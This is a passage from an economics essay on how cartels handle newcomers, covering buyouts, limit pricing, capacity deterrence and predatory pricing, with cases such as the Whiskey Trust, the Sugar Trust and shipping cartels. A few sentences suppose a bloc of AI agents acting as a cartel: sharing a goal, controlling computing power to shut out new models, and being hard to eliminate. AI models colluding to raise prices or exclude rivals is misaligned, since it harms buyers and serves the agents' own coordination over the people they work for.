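Outsiders may also merge with each other and become large enough to want to join the bloc. Bos and Harrington simulated mergers in 100,000 random markets for each number of firms from five to ten. With nine firms, mergers between two medium-sized ones raised the price most, by an average of 0.017 on a scale where a monopolist would charge 0.50. Mergers between two small firms raised it by about half as much, and mergers between two large ones had no effect because both would have been in the bloc anyway.

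The model assumes that any firm can join, but cartels are often choosier. The vitamin B1 cartel did not include Chinese producers, and its share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% in its first three years. Bos and Harrington suggest that the European, Japanese and Korean members may have left the Chinese firms out because they did not know them well, though the Chinese firms may not have wanted to join. Podolny and Scott Morton, cited by Levenstein and Suslow, found that a British shipping cartel was more likely to admit entrants whose owners had high social status and to attack the others. Levenstein and Suslow also list cartels in bromine and sugar that took in at least one newcomer without disrupting their prices.

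### The railroads out of Chicago

Admitting newcomers can weaken a cartel even when they join willingly. The best-studied example is the Joint Executive Committee, through which American railroads openly fixed the price of carrying freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast from 1880 to 1886. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) describes how the committee set official rates, gave each railroad a share of the tonnage, and settled accounts between those that carried more than their share and those that carried less. Weekly reports in the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* listed how much each company carried.

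Collusion broke down several times, and economists have used the case to test a theory of why price wars happen. In this theory, as described in *Three essays on collusion and mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2002), a firm that sees only its own sales cannot tell whether a bad week comes from weak demand or a rival's secret discount. If firms ignored bad weeks, any of them could cheat without being punished, so they respond to a very bad week with a temporary price war, even though nobody may have cheated.

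Vasconcelos (2004), in *Entry Effects on Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, added entry to this theory. Incumbents can respond to a newcomer by letting the cartel collapse or by accommodating it. He shows that cooperation is less stable when entry is cheap and when the incumbents accommodate. This is likely because members who expect to share with more firms later have less to lose by cheating now. He also tested the theory on the railroads and found that the cartel was less stable when it had more members.

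If larger cartels have more price wars, shippers can gain from a new railroad even if it joins the cartel. In the ten-member example, by contrast, buyers got nothing from the first eight newcomers. The railroad evidence that larger cartels have more price wars is only moderately strong, because the cartel lasted just over six years and the effect of a change in membership is hard to separate from whatever else changed at the same time. Mariuzzo and Walsh attribute the breakdowns to unexpected shocks in the grain markets. Both explanations could be right, since the number of members may determine how large a shock the cartel can survive.

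The committee also had competitors it could not absorb. Ships carried corn across the Great Lakes, and it then went by canal to New York. The trip took about three weeks, compared with three days by rail, but it was cheaper. Mariuzzo and Walsh cite an estimate that 95% of the corn went by water when the lakes were free of ice. New York merchants stored grain for the winter, so the ships put pressure on the railroads' rates all year.

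### Why buying one entrant attracts another

Entry for buyout means entering a market mainly to be bought by the incumbents. *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988) showed that the prospect of a sale can make entry profitable where it would otherwise lose money. A later textbook chapter, *Entry* (Rasmusen, 1999), gives a worked example.

Demand is again 100 − P. Each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, each unit of output costs another 10 to make, and any firm that stays in the market pays a fixed cost of 601. If a newcomer and the incumbent each have 30 units of capacity and compete, the price is 40 and each firm has 299 left after production and fixed costs. The newcomer spent 300 on its factory, so it loses 1 and would not enter without the possibility of a buyout.

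Now suppose the incumbent can buy the newcomer after it has built its factory. The combined firm would make 45 units, sell them at 55 and earn 1,424, compared with a total of 598 if the two firms stayed separate. If they split the extra 826 equally, the newcomer gets its 299 plus 413, or 712, for a factory that cost 300. The incumbent also gets 712, which leaves it with 412 after paying for its own factory, compared with the 999 it would have earned if nobody had been able to enter.

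The incumbent could announce that it will never buy a newcomer, but once the factory exists, refusing to buy it costs the incumbent 413. Building spare capacity to threaten a low price does not work either, because the further competition would push profits down, the more the incumbent gains from a buyout and the more the newcomer can ask for.

The combined firm charges 55, slightly less than the 60 buyers would pay if entry were impossible, because it has more capacity than it needs. Rasmusen points out that this gain to buyers depends on the numbers chosen. Buyers would have paid 40 if the two firms had stayed separate.

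When a newcomer sells out to the cartel at a profit, others learn that they could do the same, and the seller now has the money and experience to do it again. In the ten-member example, the cartel earned 100 a year and a newcomer could enter for 50. Buying out two newcomers a year would use up the cartel's whole profit, even if it paid them no more than their entry costs.

Rasmusen argues that having many potential entrants may discourage entry for buyout. If others are waiting, buying out the first one does the incumbent little good, so it will offer very little, and nobody wants to enter first. He also finds that entry for buyout can be less attractive when there are several incumbents. One plausible reason is that each incumbent would like the others to pay. This would make buyouts harder for a cartel than for a single firm, unless the members agree on how to share the cost.

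So the cycle can start if the incumbents believe each purchase will be the last, but it may not start if they expect many entrants and refuse to pay the first one much.

### The Whiskey Trust

American distillers made this mistake in the 1890s. Troesken (1998), in *Exclusive Dealing and the Whiskey Trust, 1890-1895*, describes how they first tried to limit production by agreement in the early 1880s. New distilleries and disloyal members defeated these attempts, so in 1887 the distillers formed a trust, which put member companies under joint management. Eventually 86 distilleries joined, and the trust kept only ten or twelve running.

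Some of the distilleries that it closed had reopened to compete with it. To avoid having to buy the same competitor twice, it often leased the land and buildings for up to 25 years and removed or destroyed the machinery. This stopped people from using the old distilleries, but evidently not from building new ones.

In the early 1890s the trust bought six new distilleries, including two in Chicago that were among the five largest in the world. One of these, Shufeldt, had refused to join for years. It sold out in June 1891, four months after police arrested the trust's secretary for allegedly offering a man $25,000 to blow it up. The trust now made 95% of the country's legal spirits, the raw alcohol for cheap whiskey.

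By this time the trust was also paying whiskey wholesalers to avoid its competitors. It first cut its price to win the wholesalers over, then gradually raised it. Some of its customers built their own distilleries. Martin Cook, a New York whiskey blender, did so with several other firms because the trust charged too much. Other entrants followed, and by 1893 new distilleries were appearing "like mushrooms in the night", as one observer put it.

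The trust also tried to buy out entrants, but they built distilleries faster than it could buy them. John McNulta, whom a court later put in charge of the company, testified that some owners took the trust's shares as payment, sold them and used the money to build again. In some cases the trust bought two or three distilleries from the same people.

The purchases left the trust short of cash. It borrowed to cover ordinary expenses until banks refused to lend, and then stopped paying rent to some of the distillers whose property it had leased. Many of them left the trust and began to compete with it, including the owners of the Monarch distillery in Peoria, Illinois, then the largest in the world. In January 1895, about four years after the trust had bought nearly all its rivals, it went into receivership, and a court took control of its affairs.

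Repeated buyouts were probably only one of the causes. Some shareholders accused the managers of running the company badly and speculating in its shares. The trust also faced illegal competitors, which it could hardly buy out. When the government raised the tax on spirits from 90 cents to $1.10 a gallon in August 1894, the price before tax fell from 27 cents to 14 over the following months. Troesken takes this as a sign that untaxed stills could expand quickly. Officials seized 1,016 of them that year, up from 583 in 1890.

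Troesken attributes the trust's collapse mostly to competition, noting that the Illinois Supreme Court did not order its dissolution until June 1895, when a receiver already controlled it. Clay and Troesken (2002), in *Strategic Behavior in Whiskey Distilling, 1887–1895*, later attributed the trust's failure to keep out competitors partly to state antitrust enforcement. But the timing of the court's order and McNulta's testimony about the repeated sales suggest that the trust would have run out of money even if the courts had not acted.

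## Can a bloc stop newcomers before they enter?

The Whiskey Trust ran out of money buying distilleries that outsiders had built. A bloc can also try to discourage outsiders before they spend anything on a factory. The obvious way is to charge less. The limit price is the highest price at which no newcomer finds it worthwhile to enter.

In the running market the limit price is 20, but the bloc earns more at 35, even though it then shares the market with outsiders. White writes in *Monopoly and Dominant Firms* that the same is generally true of dominant firms. But if a newcomer has to pay a large fixed cost before it can sell anything, a modest price cut might keep it out.

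### The limit price and its flaw

Joe Bain, Paolo Sylos-Labini and Franco Modigliani developed the theory of the limit price in the 1940s and 1950s. In the theory's simplest form, a newcomer expects the incumbents to keep their output unchanged after it enters.

Suppose the bloc and the newcomer can both make units for 10, buyers again want 100 minus the price, and entering costs 225, which the newcomer must earn back within a year. If the bloc makes 60 units, the price is 40. A newcomer that expects those 60 units to stay on the market does best to add 15, which pushes the price down to 25. It then earns 15 on each unit, or 225, which only covers the cost of entering. The limit price is therefore 40, and the bloc earns 1,800 by charging it, not much less than the 2,025 it could earn at 55.

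But if the newcomer enters anyway and makes its 15 units, the bloc earns only 900 by still making 60, and it would do better to cut back. Once both firms adjust to each other, each makes 30 units and earns 900, which leaves the newcomer with 675 after its entry cost. A newcomer that foresees this will enter however low the price was beforehand.

Hall (2008), in *Potential Competition, Limit Pricing, and Price Elevation from Exclusionary Conduct*, writes that modern theory began with the observation that prices before and after entry have no logical connection. To deter a newcomer, the bloc has to take a step now that it cannot undo and that will make a low price its best choice later. Buying machines that it could resell at full value would not deter the newcomer, who would expect the bloc to resell them.

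### A low price as evidence of low costs

A low price can still deter entry if the newcomer learns something from it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, studied an established firm that knows something the newcomer doesn't, such as its own costs.

Suppose the bloc's unit cost is either 10 or 30, and the newcomer cannot tell which. The newcomer's unit cost is 20, and entering costs it 700. The bloc is the only seller this year, and the newcomer may sell next year. Before subtracting the entry cost, the newcomer would earn 900 against a bloc with a unit cost of 30 but only about 544 against one with a unit cost of 10, so entry would be profitable only in the first case.

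If nobody threatened to enter, the low-cost bloc would charge 55 and the high-cost bloc 65. But a newcomer can't conclude from a price of 55 that the bloc has low costs, because the high-cost bloc could charge 55 too. Doing so would reduce its profit this year by only 100, and keeping the newcomer out is worth 825 to it next year. It would be willing to imitate any price above about 36, so a low-cost bloc has to charge about 36 to convince the newcomer that its costs are low. That costs it 361 this year and saves it 914 next year.

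In this outcome, the newcomer enters exactly when it would have if it had known the bloc's costs, and buyers pay 36 for a year instead of 55. If the newcomer already thinks there is a better than 56% chance that the bloc's costs are low, both kinds of bloc can instead charge 55. The newcomer then learns nothing from the price and stays out, even when it could have made a profit. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that entry may be less likely, equally likely or more likely than if the newcomer knew everything.

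The signal costs more when more is at stake. If a successful bluff kept the newcomer out for four years, a high-cost bloc would imitate any price above about 8, so a low-cost bloc would have to sell below its own unit cost to show that its costs are low. This may partly explain why Toxvaerd's *Dynamic limit pricing* finds that limit pricing gets harder to sustain when firms are more patient or the market lasts longer.

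Incumbents that set their prices separately also find it hard to mislead a newcomer. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1991) extends the model to several firms that all know the industry's costs. The newcomer sees every firm's price, so one firm cannot mislead it alone, and in the most plausible outcome none of them changes its price before entry. A cartel that agrees on a single price could presumably mislead a newcomer as well as one firm can.

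### Capacity that the bloc has already paid for

Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit looked for a way to make the threat believable. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, sets out Dixit's 1980 model. The incumbent builds capacity, the newcomer decides whether to enter, and then they compete. The incumbent can add capacity later but cannot recover the money it has already spent on it.

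Suppose the capacity to make one unit costs 30, and making the unit costs another 10. A newcomer that hasn't built any capacity counts the full 40, while a bloc that has already built its capacity counts only the 10, because it can't recover the 30 by leaving that capacity idle.

If the bloc builds no capacity in advance, it and the newcomer each make 20 units after entry, and the newcomer earns 400 before its entry cost. If the bloc builds capacity for 36 units, the newcomer's most profitable output is 12 units, which sell at 52 each and earn it 144 before its entry cost. The bloc would still use all its capacity. Its last unit sells for 52 but lowers the price of its other units by about 1 each, so it adds roughly 16 to revenue, more than the 10 it costs to make. If the bloc still had to pay for the capacity, that unit would cost 40, and the bloc would cut its output.

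Beyond 40 units, another unit would bring in less than 10 after entry, so the bloc would leave any further machines idle. Because the newcomer can foresee this, the extra machines don't deter it. It would earn 100 against 40 units, so the bloc cannot keep out a newcomer whose entry cost is below 100.

| Newcomer's entry cost | Capacity the bloc builds | Does the newcomer enter? | Price | Bloc's profit |
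|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30 | No | 70 | 900 |
| 144 | 36 | No | 64 | 864 |
| 121 | 38 | No | 62 | 836 |
| 81 | 30 | Yes | 55 | 450 |

With an entry cost of 250, the possibility of entry changes neither what the bloc builds nor the price. Hall points out that making entry slightly easier is useless in such a market. For example, reducing the entry cost from 300 to 250 would change nothing. Reducing it from 144 to 121, however, would lower the price from 64 to 62 without anyone entering, so a regulator who judged the reform by the number of new firms would wrongly call it a failure.

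Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity as a warning to entrants. In Dixit's version, firms use all their capacity, because any machine worth running after entry is also worth running before it. Later work has partly revived Spence's idea. The AUEB notes mention a 1985 model with an unusual demand curve, in which firms again hold idle capacity. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) found that an incumbent may also do so when firms compete on price and capacity takes time to build.

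How well this would work for a bloc of AI agents depends on how the bloc gets its computers. Servers rented by the hour are like Hall's resaleable machines and would deter nobody.

The effects of a low price can also be hard to undo. Hall thinks the most interesting cases are products that are hard to switch away from, such as desktop operating systems. A newcomer will later have to persuade every customer who signed up at the low price to switch, by charging less or offering something better.

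### High profits now and decline later

Newcomers rarely arrive all at once, and a bloc that faces slow entry may prefer to profit from high prices for as long as it can. Gaskins (1971), also in an article called *Dynamic limit pricing*, assumed that outsiders' sales grow in proportion to the gap between the price and the limit price:

growth in outsiders' sales per year = *k* × (P − L)

Here L is the limit price and *k* measures how fast outsiders respond.

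Suppose outsiders can make units for 20 each, so L is 20, and their annual sales grow each year by 0.2 units for every 1 that the price is above L. The bloc's cost is 10, as usual, and it values profit a year from now about 10% less than profit today. If there are no outsiders in the market to begin with, the bloc does best by charging about 35 at first and letting the price fall gradually.

| Year | Price | Bloc sells | Outsiders sell | Bloc's yearly profit |
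|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 | 1,643 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 48.6 | 23.1 | 891 |
| 20 | 24.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 580 |
| Long run | 20 | 30 | 50 | 300 |

If the bloc charged 20 from the start, it would keep everyone out and earn 800 a year forever. Under the high-price plan, it earns less than 800 a year after about 12 years and ends up with well under half the market. The high-price plan is still worth about 30% more in total, because the more profitable years come first. If outsiders grew at least three and a half times as fast, the bloc would do best to charge 20 from the start. So a declining market share doesn't show that a bloc has made a mistake, and buyers may wait decades for the price to come down.

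U.S. Steel's share of the American market fell from two-thirds in 1901 to one-third by the 1930s. McCraw and Reinhardt agree that the decline is consistent with this kind of theory, but after examining the company's early history they doubt that the company planned it. They attribute it to chairman Elbert Gary's desire for stable prices, his fear of antitrust lawsuits, and weaknesses in the company's organisation.

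Gaskins assumes that outsiders look only at today's profit, which is implausible for a firm deciding whether to build a factory. *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe* (Berck and Perloff, 1987) keeps the rest of the model but lets outsiders foresee future prices. A dominant firm with lower costs then drives all of them out. If there are few outsiders at the start, it first charges a high price, then cuts the price below the outsiders' cost until the last one has left, and finally raises it to the limit price and keeps it there. The price never falls below the dominant firm's own cost.

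In Berck and Perloff's numerical example, the dominant firm's profits are worth $7,354 if outsiders lack foresight and $9,472 if they have it. Foresight also raises the outsiders' profits, from $141 to $212, because fewer of them enter and those that do know when to leave. Buyers' surplus falls from $8,870 to $5,715. A dominant firm may therefore want to announce its future prices.

However, the dominant firm in this model has to commit to all its future prices at the start. The same difficulty undermined the original limit price. If outsiders doubt that a bloc will go through with the low-price years, the announcement will not keep them away. Berck and Perloff also suggest that fear of antitrust action may explain why dominant firms rarely drive out every competitor. General Motors, for instance, apparently thought a market share above 60% would get it prosecuted.

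### Who pays to keep newcomers out?

A bloc also faces a free-rider problem that a single firm doesn't. If one member builds extra capacity that keeps a newcomer out, the other members benefit without paying for it. Each may therefore wait for the others to build, and the bloc would then do too little to deter entry.

Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that incumbents acting separately don't necessarily free-ride on each other's efforts to keep newcomers out, and may even deter too much entry. In their model, the incumbents sell identical products and commit to their output before the newcomer decides whether to enter.

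If two such firms have a unit cost of 10 and face a newcomer with the same unit cost and an entry cost of 25, they must produce 80 units in total to keep it out. That brings the price down to 20, so each earns 400 if they share the output equally. Both would prefer to let the newcomer in, since each would then make 30 units and earn 450 at a price of 25. But either of them could then raise its output to 50, keep the newcomer out and earn 500, leaving the other with 300. Because a firm that holds back risks being the one left with 300, they end up deterring entry and earning 400 each.

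Neither firm free rides here, because the firms deter entry by selling more and each unit sold still earns a margin. Each firm therefore wants to deter entry itself. If the two formed a cartel, they would cut their total output to 45 units and let the newcomer in. The price would be 32.5, and they would earn 1,012.5 between them instead of 800. A cartel can therefore let in a newcomer that competing firms would keep out, though buyers pay more.

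The result changes when products differ. Kovenock and Roy, in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, point out that a firm with a distinctive product mainly lowers its own price when it expands, so it may prefer that the others expand instead. If the products differ enough, entry can occur even though all the existing firms would earn more by preventing it, which Kovenock and Roy call a coordination failure. They note that in an earlier model by Douglas Bernheim, when deterrence is jointly profitable, either no firm invests in it or the firms invest just enough to prevent entry. Bernheim expected informal talks among the firms to lead to the second outcome.

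Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) found that a merger can increase spending on entry deterrence, because the merged firms no longer rely on each other to pay for it. A cartel could get the same benefit by splitting the expense, if its members can agree on how much each pays. AI agents that all had the same goal would not need to negotiate, since it would not matter to that goal which of them paid.

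### Airlines threatened by Southwest

It is hard to observe a firm responding to an entrant that hasn't arrived. US airlines offer an unusually good opportunity because Southwest, a low-cost carrier, expanded one airport at a time. It added 21 airports between 1993 and 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*.

When Southwest starts serving a new city, it becomes much more likely to soon open routes between that city and others it already serves, because it now has staff and gates at both ends. In *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2005) found that other airlines cut fares significantly on such routes, and that over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it started flying them.

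This is strong evidence that an outsider can lower prices without selling anything. Why the airlines cut their fares is less clear. In their 2008 revision of the study, Goolsbee and Syverson found mixed evidence on whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out. The airlines may instead have accepted that Southwest was coming and tried to win customers' loyalty before it arrived. An earlier version of the study found suggestive evidence for this in frequent flyer programmes, but only weak evidence of the added capacity that Dixit's model predicts.

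Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020), in *A model of dynamic limit pricing*, favour the signalling explanation. In their model an airline's costs change over time, so it has to keep signalling through low fares. Their calibrated model predicts a pattern of fare cuts across routes similar to the one in the data. That shows signalling could produce cuts as large as those observed, but a good fit doesn't rule out the loyalty explanation.

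*Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) uses newer data, from 1999 to 2022. It estimates that incumbents cut fares by 6–8% before Southwest entered and by 16–18% afterwards, so between a third and a half of the cut came before entry. It also finds that incumbents increased capacity by 10–40% before entry, in some cases up to six quarters before Southwest served both airports.

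The increase in capacity fits Dixit's theory better than the earlier results did, but its timing leaves the cause unclear. Airlines may have guessed where Southwest would go next, or they may have added flights because demand on those routes was growing, which may also have attracted Southwest. The early fare cuts are better established than the early capacity increases because two studies of different periods found them, though the studies disagree about the size and timing of the cuts.

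### Making entry more expensive

A bloc that lowers its price or builds extra factories to keep newcomers away gives up some profit. It would rather raise the newcomers' costs, a tactic that White calls exclusionary behaviour and others call raising rivals' costs.

Suppose the outsiders in the running example are foreign, and the bloc persuades its government to put a tariff of 10 on each unit they sell. Their cheapest unit now costs 30, and they supply P − 30. The bloc's best price rises from 35 to 37.5, and its profit from 1,250 to about 1,513. The outsiders' sales fall by half, from 15 units to 7.5. A tariff of 20 would shut them out at a price of 40. The bloc would then earn 1,800 and would not need anyone to believe its threats.

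Levenstein and Suslow list lobbying for tariffs among cartels' methods. They also observe that entry becomes more likely the longer a cartel lasts, because outsiders have had more time to respond to its prices. A tariff can therefore become more valuable to a cartel as it ages. But every member gains from a tariff whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, and the lobbying itself earns no margin, so the free riding that Gilbert and Vives ruled out could easily occur here. A tariff also does not stop newcomers inside the country.

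A bloc can avoid that gap by controlling an input. If every outsider needs a material that only the bloc owns, the bloc can sell it to them for 10 a unit above cost. Their costs then rise as they would under the tariff, but the bloc collects the money. It charges 40 for the finished product and earns 1,600 in total. It would earn more by refusing to sell them the material, which would bring back the price of 55 and the profit of 2,025. For AI agents, the obvious input to control would be the computing power that new models need.

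Contracts with buyers can also shut out newcomers, as the Whiskey Trust tried to do by paying wholesalers to avoid its competitors. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained in 1987 why buyers might agree to a contract that protects a monopoly. The AUEB notes give a numerical version, which is easier to follow with every amount multiplied by 100.

A buyer wants one unit and would pay up to 100 for it. The existing seller can make it for 50. A potential newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, the newcomer enters and charges 50 if its cost is below 50. Otherwise, the existing seller charges 100. The buyer gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average.

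The seller now offers a price of 75, with a penalty of 50 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer is guaranteed a gain of 25, so it has no reason to refuse. But a newcomer must charge no more than 25 to win the sale, because the buyer would also have to pay the penalty. The chance of entry falls from one-half to one-quarter, and newcomers with costs between 25 and 50 stay out although they could make the unit more cheaply than the existing seller.

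The seller's expected profit rises from 25 to 31.25, partly because it collects the penalty when a very efficient newcomer enters. The newcomer's expected profit falls from 12.5 to about 3. The buyer is no worse off, so it has no reason to object, and the newcomer, which loses most, has no say in the contract.

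## Does it pay to drive outsiders out with low prices?

Once an outsider is selling, a bloc may try to drive it out with very low prices. Predation means giving up profit now to drive a rival out or scare others off, in the hope of higher prices later. Earning the lost profit back is called recoupment. OPEC's possible squeeze on shale in 2014 differed from predation because it could have been profitable even if the price had never risen again.

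In the running market, cutting the price from 35 to 20 makes the outsiders stop producing but lowers the bloc's annual profit from 1,250 to 800, so a year of predation costs it 450. If the outsiders then stayed away for good, the bloc could charge 55 and earn 2,025 a year, 775 more than before the price cut, and would recoup the 450 in about seven months. But these outsiders pay nothing to enter, so they would start producing again as soon as the price rose above 20, and the bloc would not recoup its loss.

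The outsiders' entire surplus at a price of 35 is 112.5 a year, so the bloc loses 4 for every 1 they lose.

### The Chicago critique

For decades, most accounts of Standard Oil held that it built its monopoly by underselling rivals in one place after another. Aaron Director of the University of Chicago doubted this on logical grounds alone and suggested that a colleague check the record of the trial that led to the company's break-up in 1911. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, reported little or no evidence of the practice. Standard Oil had mostly bought its competitors, including 123 refineries.

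McGee also explained why predation should rarely pay. His argument is clearest when the rival has the same costs as the predator. Suppose the bloc and its only competitor both make units for 10 each, but the competitor can make at most 24. If the bloc tolerates the rival, its best price is 43, at which the bloc earns 1,089 and the rival 792. To make the rival lose money, the bloc has to charge less than 10. At a price of 4, buyers want 96 units. The rival sells 24 and loses 144, while the bloc has to sell the other 72 and loses 432. McGee used the same three-to-one ratio because Standard Oil often had three-quarters of the market. The bloc also gives up the 1,089 it could have earned by tolerating the rival, so a year of predation costs it 1,521.

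The rival can do better by shutting down until the price recovers. The bloc then has to supply all 96 units and loses 576. Even if the rival goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy its factory and restart production when the price rises. An AI model would be even harder to get rid of, because storing its files costs very little.

Buying the rival looks cheaper than driving it out. Without the rival, the bloc would earn 936 a year more than it does now, while the rival's owner makes 792 a year. Any yearly payment between 792 and 936 leaves both better off, and the bloc can charge the high price at once. Robert Bork, who popularized the Chicago view of antitrust, called predation by price cutting "foolish and self-defeating".

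Kaplow and Shapiro reply that antitrust law would now probably forbid such a purchase, and that a predator can make a price war cheaper by cutting prices only for the rival's customers. Even where purchases are legal, the bloc may get a lower price if the rival expects a price war. Suppose a year of fighting persuades the rival to sell for 396 a year instead of 792. The bloc has spent 1,521 to save 396 a year, a return of 26%.

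### A reputation for fighting

A price war may also be worth more than the market it is fought over if it deters other entrants. In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a difficulty with this idea. In his example, a chain has shops in 20 towns and faces one possible entrant in each, one town after another. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share the market if that costs less than fighting. The last entrant knows this, whatever the chain did before, so fighting in the 19th town achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the chain never fights. Economists call this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect a real chain to fight at least the early entrants.

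In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt among entrants resolves the paradox. Suppose entrants think there is a 1% chance that the chain is of a kind that always fights. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even one market would reveal that it is ordinary. Suppose also that an entrant would lose as much in a war as it would gain by sharing, and that keeping an entrant out is worth more to the chain than a war costs. Kreps and Wilson's model then implies that the first 14 entrants stay out without the chain having to fight any of them, and that entry begins only in the 15th town.

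Two laboratory experiments that Kaplow and Shapiro describe fit this theory. Isaac and Smith had a large firm compete with one smaller firm under conditions that arguably favoured predation, but found none. Jung, Kagel and Levin had a monopolist face a series of different entrants over eight periods, and found frequent predation. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the series of entrants may not fully explain the different results.

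### Rivals that run out of money

McGee also asked why a rival that would be profitable after a price war could not borrow enough to survive it. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein answered this in 1990. A lender often can't tell whether a firm's poor results come from bad luck or bad management, so it may motivate managers by threatening to stop lending if results are poor. That threat gives competitors a reason to hurt the firm's results.

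An entrant can protect itself by arranging a large line of credit in advance. If the bloc knows about it, a price war is pointless, and the entrant may never need to draw on the money.

### When the entrants keep coming

When entrants keep coming, the bloc has a harder time recouping its losses because it has less time to charge high prices between price wars. In the running example, the bloc could charge 20 in up to 63% of years and 55 in the rest, and still earn more on average than by always charging 35. Against the rival with equal costs, that limit is 38%. But a long line of entrants also weakens McGee's case for buying rivals, since each purchase can attract more of them, as the Whiskey Trust discovered.

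Selten's reasoning that fighting entrants isn't credible depends on everyone knowing which entrant is the last. Milgrom and Roberts strengthened the reputation argument by showing that fighting becomes credible if there is always a sufficient chance of another entrant. But a reputation for fighting deters entrants only if they know about past price wars and care about losses. If they enter regardless, the bloc has to pay for a new price war each time.

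The argument about finance is weaker when one entrant follows another, because ruining the first doesn't reduce the next one's funds. Predatory pricing could still work if lenders had seen so many failures that they refused to finance anyone in the industry.

### Price wars at sea

Shipping cartels offer unusually good evidence on which entrants a bloc chooses to fight, because predation was legal and the members wrote about it openly. *Entry and Predation* covers 47 attempts to enter routes from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East. The cartels started price wars against 14 of the entrants, drove out six and eventually admitted the other eight. They admitted 28 of the 33 entrants they did not fight. A typical war lasted about three months and halved freight rates to the ports the entrant served.

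When Austrian Lloyd entered the Bombay route in 1881, the rate fell from 20 rupees to 5 and then returned to 20, although the line had not left. This suggests that the extra ships alone did not cause the fall. The members also stated their intent in letters. In 1903, when a line called Strick wanted to enter the Bombay trade, they discussed "punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates".

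Frank Easterbrook, another Chicago critic, proposed a stricter test, which requires that low prices drive firms out and that prices then rise. The shipping study offers less evidence on this test. It gives freight rates for four wars. Two of them ended with the entrant leaving, and the later rates for those two are missing.

The cartels had reason to expect to recover their losses from low prices, because they had made it expensive for merchants to switch. A merchant who used only the cartel's ships for six months could get back about 10% of the freight bill, but only after staying loyal for another six to nine months. Anyone who used an entrant's ships before then lost the rebate.

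Eight of the 14 entrants that were less than five years old faced a price war, compared with six of the 33 older ones. After controlling for other factors, being young raised the chance of a war by about 36 percentage points. Wars were also less likely against larger companies, and when trade on the route was growing, which would have made a war more costly for the cartel.

This fits the theory that predators target rivals with little money, since young lines had usually not built up reserves. But the study did not have the entrants' accounts, and young lines also had fewer established customers. It found little sign that cartels fought to maintain a reputation, because the time since the last war did not affect the chance of a new one. This is weak evidence against the reputation theory, since there were only 36 cases and a cartel with a secure reputation wouldn't need to renew it.

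Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that the cartels were 40% less likely to prey on entrants whose owners had high social status. High status may have been a sign of wealth, which would again fit the theory about money. It may also have suggested that the owner would keep to the cartel's agreements.

### Who pays for a cartel's price war?

The Chicago critics thought predation even less likely for a cartel than for a single firm, because the members have to agree on how to divide the losses. In the price war against the rival with equal costs, each member of a ten-member bloc would have to sell 7.2 units at a loss of 6 per unit. A member that stayed out of the war would save about 43, and the others would have to make up its sales. Unlike the incumbents in Gilbert and Vives' model, the members lose money on every unit, so each would prefer that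 the others sell.

The burden can also be very uneven, for instance when an entrant serves only the ports where one member does most of its business. Shipping cartels dealt with this by arranging direct payments between members and by pooling revenue. Suppose five lines each put half their revenue into a common fund and split the fund equally. If a price war costs one line 100 in revenue, it pays 50 less into the fund and receives 10 less from it, so it loses 60. The other four lose 10 each.

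These arrangements were common, and there is little sign that members cheated on them. But the cartels had advantages that a secret cartel today would lack. They could sign contracts and keep joint accounts, and a member could hardly add ships to a route without the others noticing.

### The sugar trust

McGee suggested that anyone who doubted his logic look at the prices alleged predators paid for their rivals. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) does this for American sugar refining. Eighteen firms with 80% of the industry's capacity formed the Sugar Trust in December 1887, and the price of refined sugar rose by 16%. The trust and its successor company fought two price wars, each lasting about two years. The first began when Claus Spreckels, who dominated sugar refining in California, opened a plant in Philadelphia in December 1889. The second began after the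 coffee roaster Arbuckle Brothers and another refiner, Claus Doscher, entered the industry in 1898.

Richard Zerbe argued in 1969 that these price wars were just a return to competition. His claim can be checked because sugar refining costs are unusually easy to measure. Making 100 pounds of refined sugar took 107.5 pounds of raw sugar, and everything else cost about 26 cents. Genesove and Mullin found that the price was below this total for weeks at a time. Zerbe's yearly averages hid the worst months. The price was also lower than standard models of competition predict for a firm with nearly 80% of capacity.

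Both wars paused in summer, when fruit canning increased the demand for sugar and low prices cost the trust more. In the second war, the trust was willing to give up at most about $4 to reduce the entrants' profits by $1. This happens to be the same ratio as in the running market when the bloc charges 20.

The second war cost the trust about $21.1 million. When it ended, the trust's president, Henry Havemeyer, gained control of Doscher's company and two others for about $424,000 a year. Without the war, the three companies could have expected to earn between $1.4 million and $4.5 million a year, so the trust's return on its losses was between 4.4% and 19.3% a year. The lower figure would not justify the war, but it is probably too low because it assumes that the trust could have kept its old margin while its rivals expected margins less than a third as large.

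The trust's rivals did not know that the low price could not last, and the trust misled them. McGee had assumed that owners would know this, so he thought a price war was unlikely to reduce what they would accept for their firms. In 1891, Havemeyer secretly bought 45% of Spreckels' Philadelphia plant, which probably ended the fight with Spreckels. The price still fell again that autumn, and by the following spring three independent refiners in the city had sold out. Many of the trust's rivals learned of the deal only from testimony in 1912.

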